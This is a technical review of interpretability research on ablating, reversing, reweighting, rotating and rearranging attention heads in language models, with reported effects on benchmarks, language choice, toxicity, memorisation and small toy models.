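| Qwen 2.5 14B, layer 0, head 27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

Without head 29 in layer 1, Llama 3.1 8B breaks down instead of giving ordinary wrong answers. On MBPP it answers every problem with the same function, a test for prime numbers. On HumanEval it prints a string of backticks, and on multiple-choice questions it gives every option an extremely low probability. Head 31 in layer 0 attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern called an attention sink. Bair and colleagues suggest that this head may help other heads do the same, but they didn't investigate further.

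"Universal" is a slight exaggeration, because the scores for swearing and rhyming barely moved in most of these models, and in Qwen 2.5 7B their average rose by 21 points. Both tests check for individual words, so a model that can no longer write connected prose may still score well on them. Some knowledge also survived. Ablating head 31 in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its HellaSwag score by 48 points but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, by only 0.2.

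The Qwen 2.5 14B head shows how much the classification depends on the choice of tests. Ablating it lowered the programming score by 44.5 points and the general average by only 1.9. Ablating that model's five programming heads lowered the general average slightly more, by 2.2 points. A researcher who tested only programming and the general benchmarks would have called it a programming head, but ablating it also lowered the mathematics score by 20 points.

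### Reversing heads for a language or a topic

Ablating a head by lowering its gain from 1 to 0 subtracts its contribution `a` from the residual stream. Reversing the head by lowering its gain from 1 to −1 subtracts `2a`, which is the same edit at twice the size.

Su and colleagues chose five of the 208 heads in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B for their similarity to a vector for "French", and reversed them. Given 3,188 questions in French, the intact model answered 85.35% of them in French and the edited model answered 1.66% in French. For comparison, they tried to push the model away from French by adding a vector to the residual stream while it ran. At the best strength they found, 3.98% of the answers were still in French.

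All five heads are in the later layers. This agrees with earlier findings that multilingual models work largely in English internally and convert to the output language near the end. A late edit could therefore change the language of an answer without disturbing much of the computation that produces its content. But the experiment measured only the language of the answers, not their accuracy. In one published example, the user asks in French what the current language is, and the edited model wrongly replies, in English, that the prompt is in English.

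Reversing the "San Francisco" heads has more obvious side effects. When the prompt asks for five cities in California, the intact model gives a correct list that includes San Francisco. The edited model lists New York, London, Chicago, Los Angeles and San Antonio, of which only Los Angeles is in California. Su and colleagues suspect that the vector they used to find these heads represents something broader than its label. A gain of 10,000 on the same heads instead makes the model repeat "San Francisco" over and over.

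Other concepts gave similar results. Reversing the "dog" heads made the model name the hummingbird as the best-known animal that barks. These are individual examples, though. Of the four language-model concepts, Su and colleagues measured only the presence of "French" over a large set of prompts.

Su and colleagues studied intermediate gains more systematically in an image classifier. For each label, such as "tabby cat", they selected three heads and lowered their shared gain from 1 to −1. Accuracy on the target label fell quickly, eventually reaching 0%, but the classifier kept most of its accuracy over the full set of labels. They suggest that the collateral errors fall on labels similar to the target, as we would expect from the California example.

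### Toxic text, colours and numbers

*Head Pursuit* tests reversal against a stronger control. It compares each set of heads with ten random sets of the same size, spread over the same layers. Its main language model is Mistral 7B, which has 1,024 heads.

One experiment used two collections of prompts that tend to draw out offensive text. The researchers gathered toxic words from the model's answers, found the heads most closely tied to those words and reversed them by setting their gain to −1. Reversing 32 heads reduced toxic answers, as counted by a separate classifier, by 34% on one collection and 51% on the other. Reversing eight heads reduced them by 17% on both. Reversing 32 random heads increased toxic answers by 13% on the first collection and reduced them by 5% on the second. Toxic words that weren't used in the search also became less frequent. The researchers didn't measure what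 else the edit changed.

In experiments on image captions, changing a few heads impaired one ability and spared the rest. The experiments used LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which adds image input to Mistral 7B, and targeted words for colours, sentiments and quantities. The CIDEr score measures caption quality by how closely a caption matches those written by people. The table shows the results of changing 16 heads as percentages of the intact model's values.

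| Target words | Gain −1: target words | Gain −1: caption quality | Gain 5: target words | Gain 5: caption quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 18% | 91% | 139% | 92% |
| Sentiments | 10% | 98% | 497% | 90% |
| Quantities | 10% | 83% | 150% | 93% |

Part of the loss in quality comes from the intended effect, since people also mention colours and numbers in their captions. Reversing the quantity heads changes "Two men holding a large check" to "Man holding a check", which drops the number as intended but makes the caption wrong. With a gain of 5 on the same heads, the caption mentions a cheque for ten thousand dollars. The edit therefore changes how much the model writes about quantity but doesn't make the captions more accurate.

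Changing more heads usually strengthened the effect but also did some damage to other abilities. Reversing eight colour heads left 27% of the colour words and 96% of the caption quality, while reversing 32 left 14% of the colour words and 80% of the quality.

In image classification, reversing a few heads can impair one task, but it can also impair others that share those heads. Reversing eight heads chosen for traffic signs reduced the model's accuracy on traffic signs to 1% of its normal value. Reversing eight heads chosen for textures did not affect texture recognition, which the researchers take as a sign that other heads can also recognize textures. Reversing heads chosen for handwritten digits also impaired recognition of house numbers and traffic signs, both of which contain numerals.

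A similar overlap appeared in quiz questions. Reversing at least eight heads tied to country names clearly lowered Mistral's score on questions whose answer was a country, but its score on the other questions also declined, more gradually. Many of those other questions also involve geography or nationality, so the change was unlikely to affect only the country questions.

### Bypassing attention to reduce memorisation

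Language models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word, which is a problem when the text is private or copyrighted. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal tried to suppress this recall by bypassing the attention heads in one layer at a time (*Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, 2025).

Menta and colleagues replaced the attention pattern of every head in the layer with a fixed pattern in which each token attends only to itself. The value and output matrices still operate, so the layer still adds vectors to the residual stream, but it no longer moves information between tokens. They rejected the alternative of giving every head a gain of 0, which would remove the layer's entire attention contribution. They say this changes the stream enough to make the model produce gibberish.

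The researchers tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. The training data for these models is public, so it can be checked for copied text. For each family, they used 15,000 passages, most of which every model in the family had memorised. They gave each GPT-Neo model the first 150 tokens of a passage and checked whether the next 50 tokens it generated matched the original exactly.

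In the 24-layer GPT-Neo 1.3B, bypassing attention in any single layer in roughly the last quarter of the model greatly reduced exact recall and hardly affected the benchmark scores. Bypassing it in an early layer also eliminated recall, but only because the whole model stopped working properly. Its benchmark scores fell to chance and its text became incoherent. The Pythia models showed the same pattern, though recall fell less in the larger models. Scores on questions about physical common sense and school science were less affected than scores on tests of predicting how a passage continues.

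Menta and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the bypass can change the output of a single layer at the last token:

`‖change‖ ≤ (1 + ‖W‖) · M · (1 − α) + ‖ε′ − ε‖`

Here α is the share of attention that the token already gives to itself, and *M* is the largest distance between its vector and that of any other token. *W* is a linear approximation of the feed-forward block, and the last term accounts for the error in that approximation with and without the bypass. If α is close to 1, the bypass changes little because the token was already attending mostly to itself.

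A second formula gives an upper limit on the effect of a change in one layer, and allows that change to grow as it passes through the next. This could explain why early edits are more destructive, but doesn't prove that they are, because the actual change may be smaller than the limit. The evidence that early and late layers differ comes from the experiments. They tested only the most probable continuation of each passage, so a more determined attempt to extract the text might still succeed.

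### Attention damage and feed-forward damage

The experiments so far changed attention but not the feed-forward blocks. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged both and compared the results. They took their measurements from research on aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage.

The experiments used five models of about one billion parameters. Each "lesion" set between 25% and 100% of the numbers in one matrix of one layer to zero, either one of the four attention matrices or one of the three in the feed-forward block. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked the answers for symptoms such as repetition, missing function words and unclear meaning.

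At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of the answers after attention damage and in 59.4% after feed-forward damage, but the mix of symptoms differed somewhat. Feed-forward damage led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic answers, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and word forms. Within attention, damaging the query weights had similar effects to damaging the key weights, and damaging the value weights had similar effects to damaging the output weights. This fits their roles in a head, where the query and key weights determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value and output weights determine what information it passes on.

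The effects also depended on depth. Grammar problems peaked after damage to the earliest layers, and damage to roughly the last 30% of layers had almost no effect. This fits what Menta and colleagues found when they bypassed attention. In a smaller test on a 7B model, Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after ablating a single matrix in one layer. That result is hard to reconcile with the universal heads in Llama 3.1 8B, where losing one head can ruin an answer. The results may differ because the groups tested different models, layers or tasks. The aphasia tests, for example, don't include mathematics or programming.

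*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether ablating selected heads can produce a particular type of aphasia. Broca's aphasia makes speech halting and ungrammatical, whereas speech in Wernicke's aphasia is fluent but makes little sense. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts from people with and without aphasia, and on garbled model output. They then had each of 11 models tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and ablated more and more heads until the classifier assigned the model's answer to the target type. Finally, they restored any heads whose ablation was unnecessary.

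This worked in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, and the other 12 ended in garbled text. In a comparison on seven of the models, ablating whole heads reached the target in 38 of 42 cases, while a similar search that zeroed selected weights in both heads and feed-forward blocks reached it in 25. The sets of heads weren't always small. Making Llama 2 13B produce Broca-like speech took 101 heads.

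The sets of heads weren't very specific either. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke sets typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller set. When the researchers gave the edited models new prompts, the intended type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers. The models were still generally impaired, typically getting four of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions right, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. The intended aphasia probably didn't carry over because the search fitted each set of heads to a single answer. By contrast, Bair and colleagues chose their mathematics heads using 100 questions, and in Llama 3.1 8B the loss reappeared on a different test.

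## Can changing a few heads improve an ability without training?

Switching heads off can also raise a model's score. For each of the twelve combinations of model and task they studied, Nguyen and colleagues found a set of one to three heads that improved the score when switched off. Nine of the gains were below three percentage points, and the largest was 13.1 points.

Searching for a few heads to change isn't training in the usual sense, because the search doesn't use gradients and the other parameters stay the same. But choosing the heads does require questions with known answers. Several other methods keep the original parameters and fit a small set of new numbers, such as one scaling factor per head, to example data. These methods do involve training, but they train hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of billions.

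### Removing heads that get in the way

Nguyen and colleagues used three instruction-tuned models with about three billion parameters each: Llama 3.2 3B, which has 672 heads, and Qwen 2.5 3B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which have 576 each. The tasks were Arithmetic, MBPP, HellaSwag and BoolQ. For each task, they chose heads using a discovery set of questions and measured the result on a separate test set.

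To find which heads to remove, the researchers first ablate each head on its own, score the model on the discovery set, and keep the ten heads whose removal helps most. They break ties in favor of the head whose removal makes fewer correct answers wrong. They then try all 45 pairs and 120 triples of these ten heads and choose the best single head, pair or triple. They run the edited model on the test questions only after making this choice.

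Finding the edit for a model with 576 heads takes 741 evaluations. Every task except MBPP uses 2,000 discovery questions, so the model has to answer almost 1.5 million questions per task. The search therefore takes a lot of computation even without training, although applying the edit adds none.

The table gives each intact model's test score, with the gain from ablation in brackets.

| Model | Arithmetic | MBPP | HellaSwag | BoolQ |
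|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.0 (+6.3) | 47.8 (+5.2) | 71.6 (+2.1) | 78.7 (+2.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 89.5 (+1.4) | 60.4 (+1.8) | 75.0 (+1.6) | 80.2 (+2.1) |
| SmolLM3 | 70.4 (+13.1) | 50.4 (+1.6) | 75.8 (+1.3) | 82.6 (+2.4) |

SmolLM3's arithmetic score rose from 70.4% to 83.5%, or 131 more correct answers out of 1,000. Some of the other gains are small enough to be luck, such as the same model solving eight more of the 500 problems on MBPP. But all twelve scores rose, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 4,000 if the edits did nothing and each score were equally likely to rise or fall. The overall effect is therefore probably real, though the size of any particular gain is uncertain.

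The largest gain was in SmolLM3, which Nguyen and colleagues tested with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off. The edit improved the model's quick answers to arithmetic questions, but the unedited model may do better with reasoning switched on.

The experiments don't show what the removed heads were computing. A head could interfere with the calculation itself, or it could lead the model to answer in a form that the scoring program rejects. Nguyen and colleagues haven't established whether a different sample of discovery questions would identify the same heads. Like the one-by-one searches for impairment, this search can miss heads that matter only in combination.

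The paper reviews earlier cases in which the source of the trouble was clearer. In one, removing heads that cause interference between languages improved a multilingual model's performance. In another, removing certain heads helped when a model's stored knowledge contradicted the text in its prompt. In both cases, the removed heads were useful in some situations but harmful in others.

### Why training can leave such a head in place

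Training adjusts every parameter to reduce the model's total error over all the training data, so a head that causes errors on one task can remain if it prevents more errors on another. Nguyen and colleagues work this out exactly in a very small attention model.

The model learns two tasks that involve three quantities, U, V and W, each randomly +1 or −1. In task A it receives U and V, and the correct answer is *b*V, so it should ignore U. In task B it receives U and W, and the correct answer is *a*U + *c*W, so it must use U. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed and positive.

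The model has one attention layer with three heads and no feed-forward block. With the simplifications that Nguyen and colleagues make, its output is just a weighted sum, in which the missing quantity counts as 0:

`prediction = w_U · U + w_V · V + w_W · W`

Each weight is the total of what the three heads contribute to it. The average squared errors on the two tasks are then

`error_A = w_U² + (w_V − b)²`

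`error_B = (w_U − a)² + (w_W − c)²`

Training can set `w_V` to *b* and `w_W` to *c*, which removes those parts of the error. It can't remove the error from `w_U`, because task A requires a weight of 0 and task B requires *a*. The two tasks count equally, so the total error is lowest when `w_U` is *a*/2.

Suppose *a* = 2. Training settles on `w_U` = 1, and the error is 1 on each task. If a single head carries U and nothing else, ablating it sets `w_U` to 0. The error on task A falls from 1 to 0, while the error on task B rises from 1 to 4. Training keeps the head because the total error would double from 2 to 4 without it, but someone who only wants the model to do task A is better off removing it.

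This works so well because one head carries all of U. If three heads each carried a third of it, ablating one would only lower `w_U` to 2/3, and the error on task A would fall to about 0.44. Each head might also carry other things the model needs. The researchers therefore had to show that training concentrates U in one head.

Their first theorem proves that, in this model, the weights converge to the best compromise and almost all of each quantity ends up in a single head. This holds for almost any random starting values, provided they are small enough and training proceeds in small steps. Which head this is depends on the starting values.

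The concentration happens because a head with a slightly larger contribution grows faster. A head's contribution to `w_U` depends on four numbers, one each from its query, key, value and output matrices. While these are small, the contribution is roughly their product, and training raises each number at a rate proportional to the product of the other three. Suppose a head's four numbers all equal *u*, so that *u* grows at the rate *u*³. A head that starts at 0.10 then grows sharply as time approaches 50 units. A head that starts at 0.09 has only reached 0.21 by then, so the product of its four numbers is about 0.002. Once the leading head supplies the required weight, no error remains to correct, so the others stop growing.

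The second theorem deals with ablating the head that carries U. Each quantity is equally likely to be in any of the three heads, independently of the others, so the probability that this head carries neither V nor W is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In that case, ablating it lowers the error on task A by *a*²/4 and raises the error on task B by 3*a*²/4, apart from a tiny remainder.

For someone who cares only about task A, 4/9 is an underestimate. Ablating the head that carries U brings the error on task A down to almost 0 as long as V is in a different head, which has a probability of 2/3. This is true even if the head also carries W, although ablating it then does more damage to task B.

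The theorems show that successful training can leave a head whose removal improves one task. They don't show that this explains the gains in Llama, Qwen or SmolLM3, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Their model receives U, V and W ready-made, whereas a language model has to learn its features. Their model also has to give U the same weight in both tasks, whereas a language model can often tell from the prompt which task it is doing and use the same information differently. A conflict would therefore arise only where the language model fails to separate the tasks.

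If the explanation holds for real models, removing the heads that hold back arithmetic should make the model worse at something else. The published results can't confirm this because they include each edited model's score only on the task the edit was meant to improve.

### Interference weights

Harmful parts can also arise when tasks don't conflict. A model represents many more words and concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so the connections between them overlap. Learning a useful connection can then create others that do nothing or make predictions worse. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied these accidental connections in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

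Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), researchers at Anthropic, have since measured these interference weights in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model in their paper, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, has one layer, four heads and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers multiplied its matrices together to calculate how strongly each token, position and internal feature acts on the others and on the model's output. This gave 331 million "virtual weights", one for each connection.

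They measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output. They also measured its helpfulness, which is how much the model's average prediction error rises when they remove the weight. A weight is harmful if removing it lowers the error.

In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" raises the score of "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so any influence this connection has makes the prediction worse. The harm is small because other parts of the model lower the score of "utions" enough to keep its probability low.

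Most harmful weights had little effect. Within each kind of connection, the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the model's error by only 0.01 nats (the unit of the usual training error, which was about 3.3 for this model).

These measurements support the idea that training leaves harmful parts in a model, but not the mechanism that Nguyen and colleagues propose. Turner and colleagues call a weight harmful if it worsens predictions on average over the training data. But the head that carries U in the theoretical model helps on average and hurts only task A. The harmful virtual weights are weak, so a 13-point gain seems more likely to come from changing a head that is useful elsewhere, although many weak connections through the same head could add up.

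A person also can't simply delete the harmful virtual weights. The 331 million connections all come from 2.9 million stored numbers, so changing one number changes many connections. Turner and colleagues note that no edit of the original parameters corresponds to removing a single virtual weight. Ablating a head is possible, but it removes every connection through it, including the helpful ones.

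### Strengthening heads for reasoning

In the two-task model, the opposite edit would improve performance on task B. The head that carries U gives U a weight of 1, half of what task B requires. Doubling the head's gain would reduce the error on task B to 0 but raise the error on task A to 4.

Su and colleagues tried to strengthen reasoning in two models by applying the same gain to each of the five heads that best matched their "reasoning" vector. The gain was 1.4 in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.2 in the base version of Gemma 7B. On GSM8K, Llama's score rose from 84.61% to 85.44%, and Gemma's from 54.36% to 56.71%.

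GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the improvements amount to about 11 more correct answers for Llama and 31 for Gemma. With that many questions, a score near 85% has a standard error of about one point, which is more than Llama's improvement. Su and colleagues also chose the gains by grid search, trying several values and keeping the best. Unless the search uses separate questions, this can turn random variation into a small apparent improvement.

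The edits had little effect on other abilities. Gemma's scores on tests of common sense and programming stayed the same or rose by up to a point. Llama lost 1.8 points on MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP, and gained 0.6 on a similar extension of HumanEval. Su and colleagues don't consider any of these losses significant. But Llama's loss on MBPP+ is twice its gain on GSM8K, so if the loss is noise, the gain could easily be noise too.

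Even a real effect might be small. If a few heads fetch the numbers for a calculation, removing them takes away information the calculation needs. Making their output 40% stronger adds no new information, so it can help only where the right signal is present but too weak.

### Learning a gain for every head

A shared gain changes all the chosen heads by the same amount. *Attention Head Reweighting* instead gives every head its own gain and trains all the gains together on a few labelled examples. Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed the method in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* to classify text when examples are scarce, such as when a new kind of online attack appears.

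Each head's gain is `g_h = 1 + β_h`. Every β starts at 0, so the model is initially unchanged. Training then minimises

`−Σ log P(correct answer) + λ · ‖β‖`

The first term falls as the correct answers become more probable. The second penalizes the overall size of the changes, which makes the method less likely to fit quirks of a handful of examples. All the original parameters stay fixed. Afterwards, a developer can build the gains into the output matrices.

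The smallest of the four models, Llama 3.2 1B, has 512 of these numbers, and the largest, Qwen 3 8B, has 1,152. LoRA at its smallest setting trains 106,000 to 480,000 numbers on the same models. The table gives the average accuracy over the four models and six classification tasks. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA.

| Training examples | Head reweighting | LoRA | AdaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.0% | 68.3% | 71.2% |
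| 30 | 79.8% | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| 100 | 82.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

The advantage is largest with very few examples and disappears at around 100. Oikarinen and colleagues found that other fine-tuning methods did better from about 300 examples. We'd expect this if the method can only strengthen or weaken existing heads. It has little room to overfit, but it also can't give a head a new function.

The results vary by task. With ten examples, head reweighting reached 79% at telling phishing links from legitimate ones, compared with 74% for the best competing method. It was slightly worse than the best competitor at sorting news articles by topic and tweets by emotion.

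Part of the improvement comes from the format of the training inputs. Each input contained ten labelled examples, and the model had to predict each answer from the examples before it. In a comparison on two of the tasks, this format raised accuracy by about ten points for all the methods. Ordinary fine-tuning on one example at a time never did better than putting labelled examples in the prompt.

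### Which heads the training strengthened

The learned gains are easy to inspect because each head has a single number. In Llama 3.2 1B, most heads with large changes mattered for only one task. For instance, head 11 in layer 14 received a much higher gain for phishing links but not for the other tasks. At the end of each prompt in the phishing task, the head attended only to the word "Phishing" in the earlier examples.

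Two heads in layer 15, the model's last, received higher gains on all four tasks that the researchers compared. The researchers then changed only these two heads' gains, with no further training. Doubling the gains raised average accuracy from 70.7% to 71.7%, while ablating both heads lowered it to 66.8%. Here too, removing the heads had a larger effect than strengthening them. Both heads seem to help the model learn from examples in its prompt, whatever the task.

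Changing only a few heads produced part of the improvement. With 100 phishing examples, changing one head raised accuracy by about two points, and changing five raised it by about four.

Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether adapting this model to phishing detection affected its accuracy on three other tasks. After training on ten phishing examples, all the competing methods lowered accuracy on phishing detection and on the other tasks. With 30 examples, most of them improved phishing detection but still lost some accuracy on the other tasks, whereas head reweighting slightly improved it. Those three tasks also involved classifying text with examples in the prompt, so stronger general heads would help them too. The comparison did not cover abilities such as programming or open-ended writing. In early trials, head reweighting appeared less suited to tasks that need fine control over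 the output.

It may not be necessary to give every head a gain. *Focusing on Language* (2025) uses a single forward and backward pass through the model to find heads that matter for particular languages. Some of these heads serve one language, while others serve many. The paper reports that learning gains for a selection of them, just 20 numbers in total, improved accuracy on XQuAD, a multilingual test of reading comprehension.

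### Masks that replace an instruction

A gain can also select which task a model performs. Han, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction*, switched some heads off and kept the rest at full strength. With the right choice of heads, called a mask, the model performed a particular task on its input without any instruction in the prompt.

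The model's own parameters don't change, but the masks come from training. Han and colleagues' published code includes scripts for training them, including one for Llama 3.1 that uses a multilingual dataset. They describe the heads that a mask leaves on as a "functional pathway", a group that works together on the task. They say that switching off heads outside this group can improve performance on the task, which agrees with the gains from ablation in SmolLM3 and the other 3B models.

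In *AHAMask*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to language models that take sound as input. They trained one number per head, and the resulting masks worked at least as well as written instructions, both for single tasks and combinations of tasks.

A mask, like an instruction, picks out something the model can already do, so its success doesn't mean the model has gained an ability. A mask is useful if a model responds unreliably to the wording of instructions. Unlike a prompt, it can also be saved permanently in the weights, and the model would then tend to perform that one task whether or not the user asked for it.

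### Rotating a head's output

Changing a head's gain scales everything the head adds by the same factor. In *Data-scarce Behavior Editing of Language Models*, Singh, Dutta and Chakraborty (2025) argue that this is too crude. A model has to store far more associations between words than it has heads, so each head has to hold many of them. Weakening a head to suppress one bad association also weakens the good ones it holds.

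Their method, TaRot, rotates the head's output instead. It takes the mixture of value vectors *o* just before the output matrix, groups its entries into pairs, and turns each pair through a learned angle θ:

`(x, y) → (x·cos θ − y·sin θ, x·sin θ + y·cos θ)`

The vector keeps its length but points in a new direction, ideally one that favours the desired tokens.

The earlier toy model with the prompt "3 + 4 =" shows how this can help. Head A's mixture was (0.75, 0.25), and its output slice turned this into a contribution of (1.5, −0.5) to the scores for "7" and "8". Rotating the mixture clockwise by about 37 degrees gives (0.75, −0.25), which has the same length. This changes the contribution to (1.5, −1.0) and raises the probability of "7" from 73% to 82%. A gain could not produce this contribution, because it can only lengthen, shorten or reverse (1.5, −0.5).

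TaRot rotates the heads in the first half of the layers, where earlier research had located associations from pretraining. A model with *L* layers and a residual stream of length *d* needs *dL*/4 angles. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of length 4,096, so it needs 32,768 angles. This is far more than one gain per head but still few compared with the model's eight billion parameters.

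Singh and colleagues chose the angles using Bayesian optimisation and 6 to 20 labelled examples per task. This procedure tries some settings, fits a statistical model to the results, and uses that model to choose which settings to try next. It needs no gradients from the language model. For tasks that require longer text, they scored how desirable each complete answer was instead of comparing it with one reference answer.

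Researchers tested six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on four classification tasks and two writing tasks (producing positive film reviews and avoiding toxic text). Performance improved by an average of 15.6% without examples in the prompt and 14% with them.

The argument for rotation is only partly convincing. A fixed rotation preserves the information in a head's output, but it rotates everything the head produces, including the useful associations, so the output matrix and later layers receive those associations in directions they weren't trained to use. Rotation can change a head in more ways than a gain can, but it can't edit one association without affecting the others. Since the angles are constant, a developer could store the rotation as a weight edit.

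The methods differ in what they fit and in how much data they need:

| Method | What the researchers choose or fit | Data for the task | How they set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation (Nguyen and colleagues) | One to three heads to remove | 374 or 2,000 labelled questions | Search, no training |
| Amplification (Su and colleagues) | Five heads and one shared gain | 100 questions without answers to find the heads, scored questions to set the gain | Similarity scores and grid search, no training |
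| Head reweighting (Oikarinen and colleagues) | 512 to 1,200 gains | 10 to 100 labelled examples | Training with gradients |
| Head masks (Han and colleagues) | Which heads stay on | A training dataset | Training |
| Rotation (Singh and colleagues) | *dL*/4 angles | 6 to 20 labelled examples | Bayesian optimisation, no gradients |

### A failure with dispositions

All these improvements are on tasks with fairly clear measures of success. A developer might also want to change a model's disposition, such as how readily it admits uncertainty or checks its own work. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) made five attempts to do this by weakening selected heads, and none worked.

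The experiments tested two small models, Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen 3.5 0.8B, on questions about French cooking that contained errors for the model to correct. Sadasivan compared how strongly each head responded in correct and incorrect answers, selected the heads with the largest differences, and multiplied their outputs by a number below 1. Another language model then judged the edited model's answers for accuracy and for the intended disposition.

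On Gemma, weakening the heads for humility didn't change the model's humility and lowered its accuracy by seven points. Weakening the heads for self-checking changed self-checking in the wrong direction. One attempt on Qwen at first seemed to make the model humbler, although the effect didn't grow steadily as the heads got weaker. When Sadasivan repeated it with a different random seed, the model became less humble and its answers got worse.

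The fifth attempt looked for heads whose outputs point in different directions in correct and incorrect answers, but it found no real difference to adjust. Even in the best heads, the average outputs for the two groups pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.998. These heads scored well on a standard statistical measure of separation only because their outputs varied very little along the line on which Sadasivan compared them.

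Sadasivan concludes that, in models of this size, these dispositions aren't controlled by just a few heads. The way the heads were chosen may also explain the failure. Sadasivan selected them by their activity in right and wrong answers, without first ablating them to see whether they affected humility or self-checking. A head can be more active when an answer is wrong without affecting how confidently the model states it. Nguyen and colleagues instead chose heads by measuring how removing them changed the score they wanted to raise.

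An earlier part of the same project found an improvement that turned out to be false. After fine-tuning a small Qwen model, Sadasivan measured a gain of 15.3 points on HumanEval in a test that limited answers to 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the gain became a loss of 8 points. Tests of head edits can produce the same error, because an edit that changes the length or format of a model's answers can change the model's score without changing how well it solves the problems.

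The negative result covers only two dispositions, one subject and models with at most about 2.3 billion parameters. Sadasivan also only weakened heads, so strengthening some of them, or fitting a separate gain for each as Oikarinen and colleagues did, might have worked better.

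## What happens when attention heads are moved?

The edits described so far change the size or direction of what a head adds to the residual stream. Rearranging parameters can do this too, but many rearrangements don't change the model's behaviour at all, and we need to exclude those before asking what the others can do.

### Moves that change nothing

In the toy model with the prompt "3 + 4 =", the stream starts at (0.5, 1.0), head A adds (1.5, −0.5) and head B adds (0, 0.5). Suppose someone moves all four of head A's matrices into head B's place and all four of head B's into head A's. The layer now adds the same two vectors in the opposite order:

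`(0.5, 1.0) + (0, 0.5) + (1.5, −0.5) = (2.0, 1.0)`

The probability of "7" is still 73%. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives the same argument for any number of heads. The heads in a 32-head layer can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ equivalent orders. A head's number is therefore only its position in the layer, and head 5 in one model has no particular relation to head 5 in a separately trained model.

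Grouped-query attention restricts these moves. Swapping two heads in the same group requires moving only their query matrices and output slices, because the heads already share keys and values. A head moved alone to another group would lose its original keys and values, so the whole group has to move together.

Scaling offers a related freedom. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes multiplying a head's query matrix by a positive number *c* and dividing its key matrix by *c*. The two factors cancel in every dot product:

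`(c · q) · (k / c) = q · k`

Head A's scaled dot products stay at 1.1 and 0 whatever *c* is, so its attention pattern doesn't change. The same rescaling works for the value matrix and the output slice. It also works in models with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. With grouped-query attention, all the query matrices in a group need the same factor, because they share one key matrix.

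Scaling is the simplest case of a broader symmetry. Li and Shen show that any invertible matrix can replace *c* if its inverse transpose is applied to the keys, although rotary encoding rules out some of these matrices. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) concludes that a head's behaviour depends only on two products, queries with keys and values with outputs. We can therefore learn little about a head from the size of the numbers in one matrix alone. Rescaling also changes the gradients of the queries and keys in opposite directions, so ranking heads by gradient size can give different results for two models that behave identically.

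### Moving only part of a head

Rearranging attention weights changes the model's behaviour only if it separates numbers that belong together. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts how often that happens in a tiny attention layer with two heads of width four. Of the 40,320 possible orders of the layer's eight internal coordinates, 1,152 preserve the output. These orders shuffle coordinates only within each head (24 ways per head), with or without swapping the two whole heads (which doubles the count). The other 97% mix coordinates from different heads. Swapping even one coordinate between the heads changes the output, as does reordering a head's queries without its keys.

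Swapping only the output slices of heads A and B in the toy model sends each head's mixture through the wrong slice. Suppose head B attends equally to "3" and "4", which gives it the mixture (0.5, 0.5), and its output slice has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Before the swap, it adds (0, 0.5) to the stream, as before. After the swap, head A's mixture of (0.75, 0.25) goes through head B's slice and becomes (0, 0.25), and head B's mixture goes through head A's slice and becomes (1.0, 0). The stream ends at (1.5, 1.25), and the probability of "7" falls from 73% to 56%.

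Swapping the query, key and value matrices while leaving the output slices in place would have the same result, because this differs from the first edit only by swapping complete heads. In both cases, each head's output slice translates information that the other head gathered.

A partial swap like this removes two correct contributions, as ablating both heads would, and adds two mismatched ones. In the example, the mismatched vectors happen to raise the probability of "7". Without them, as when both heads are ablated, it would have fallen further, to 38%. In a real model, an editor has little control over the direction of these vectors.

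Moving a complete head to another layer keeps its four matrices together but changes the input they receive and the layers that can use their output. For example, one head in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B tends to attend to the second number in a calculation. If it were moved to layer 2, the stream might not yet contain the information it uses to find that number. In layer 30, it might find the number, but only one layer would remain to use it. Moving the head to a neighbouring layer should disrupt it less, because the contents of the stream may change only slightly over a few layers.

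### Moving whole layers

Most evidence on neighbouring layers comes from experiments on whole layers, including their feed-forward blocks. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first hardly raised a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted layers and also swapped adjacent ones. The edited models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust.

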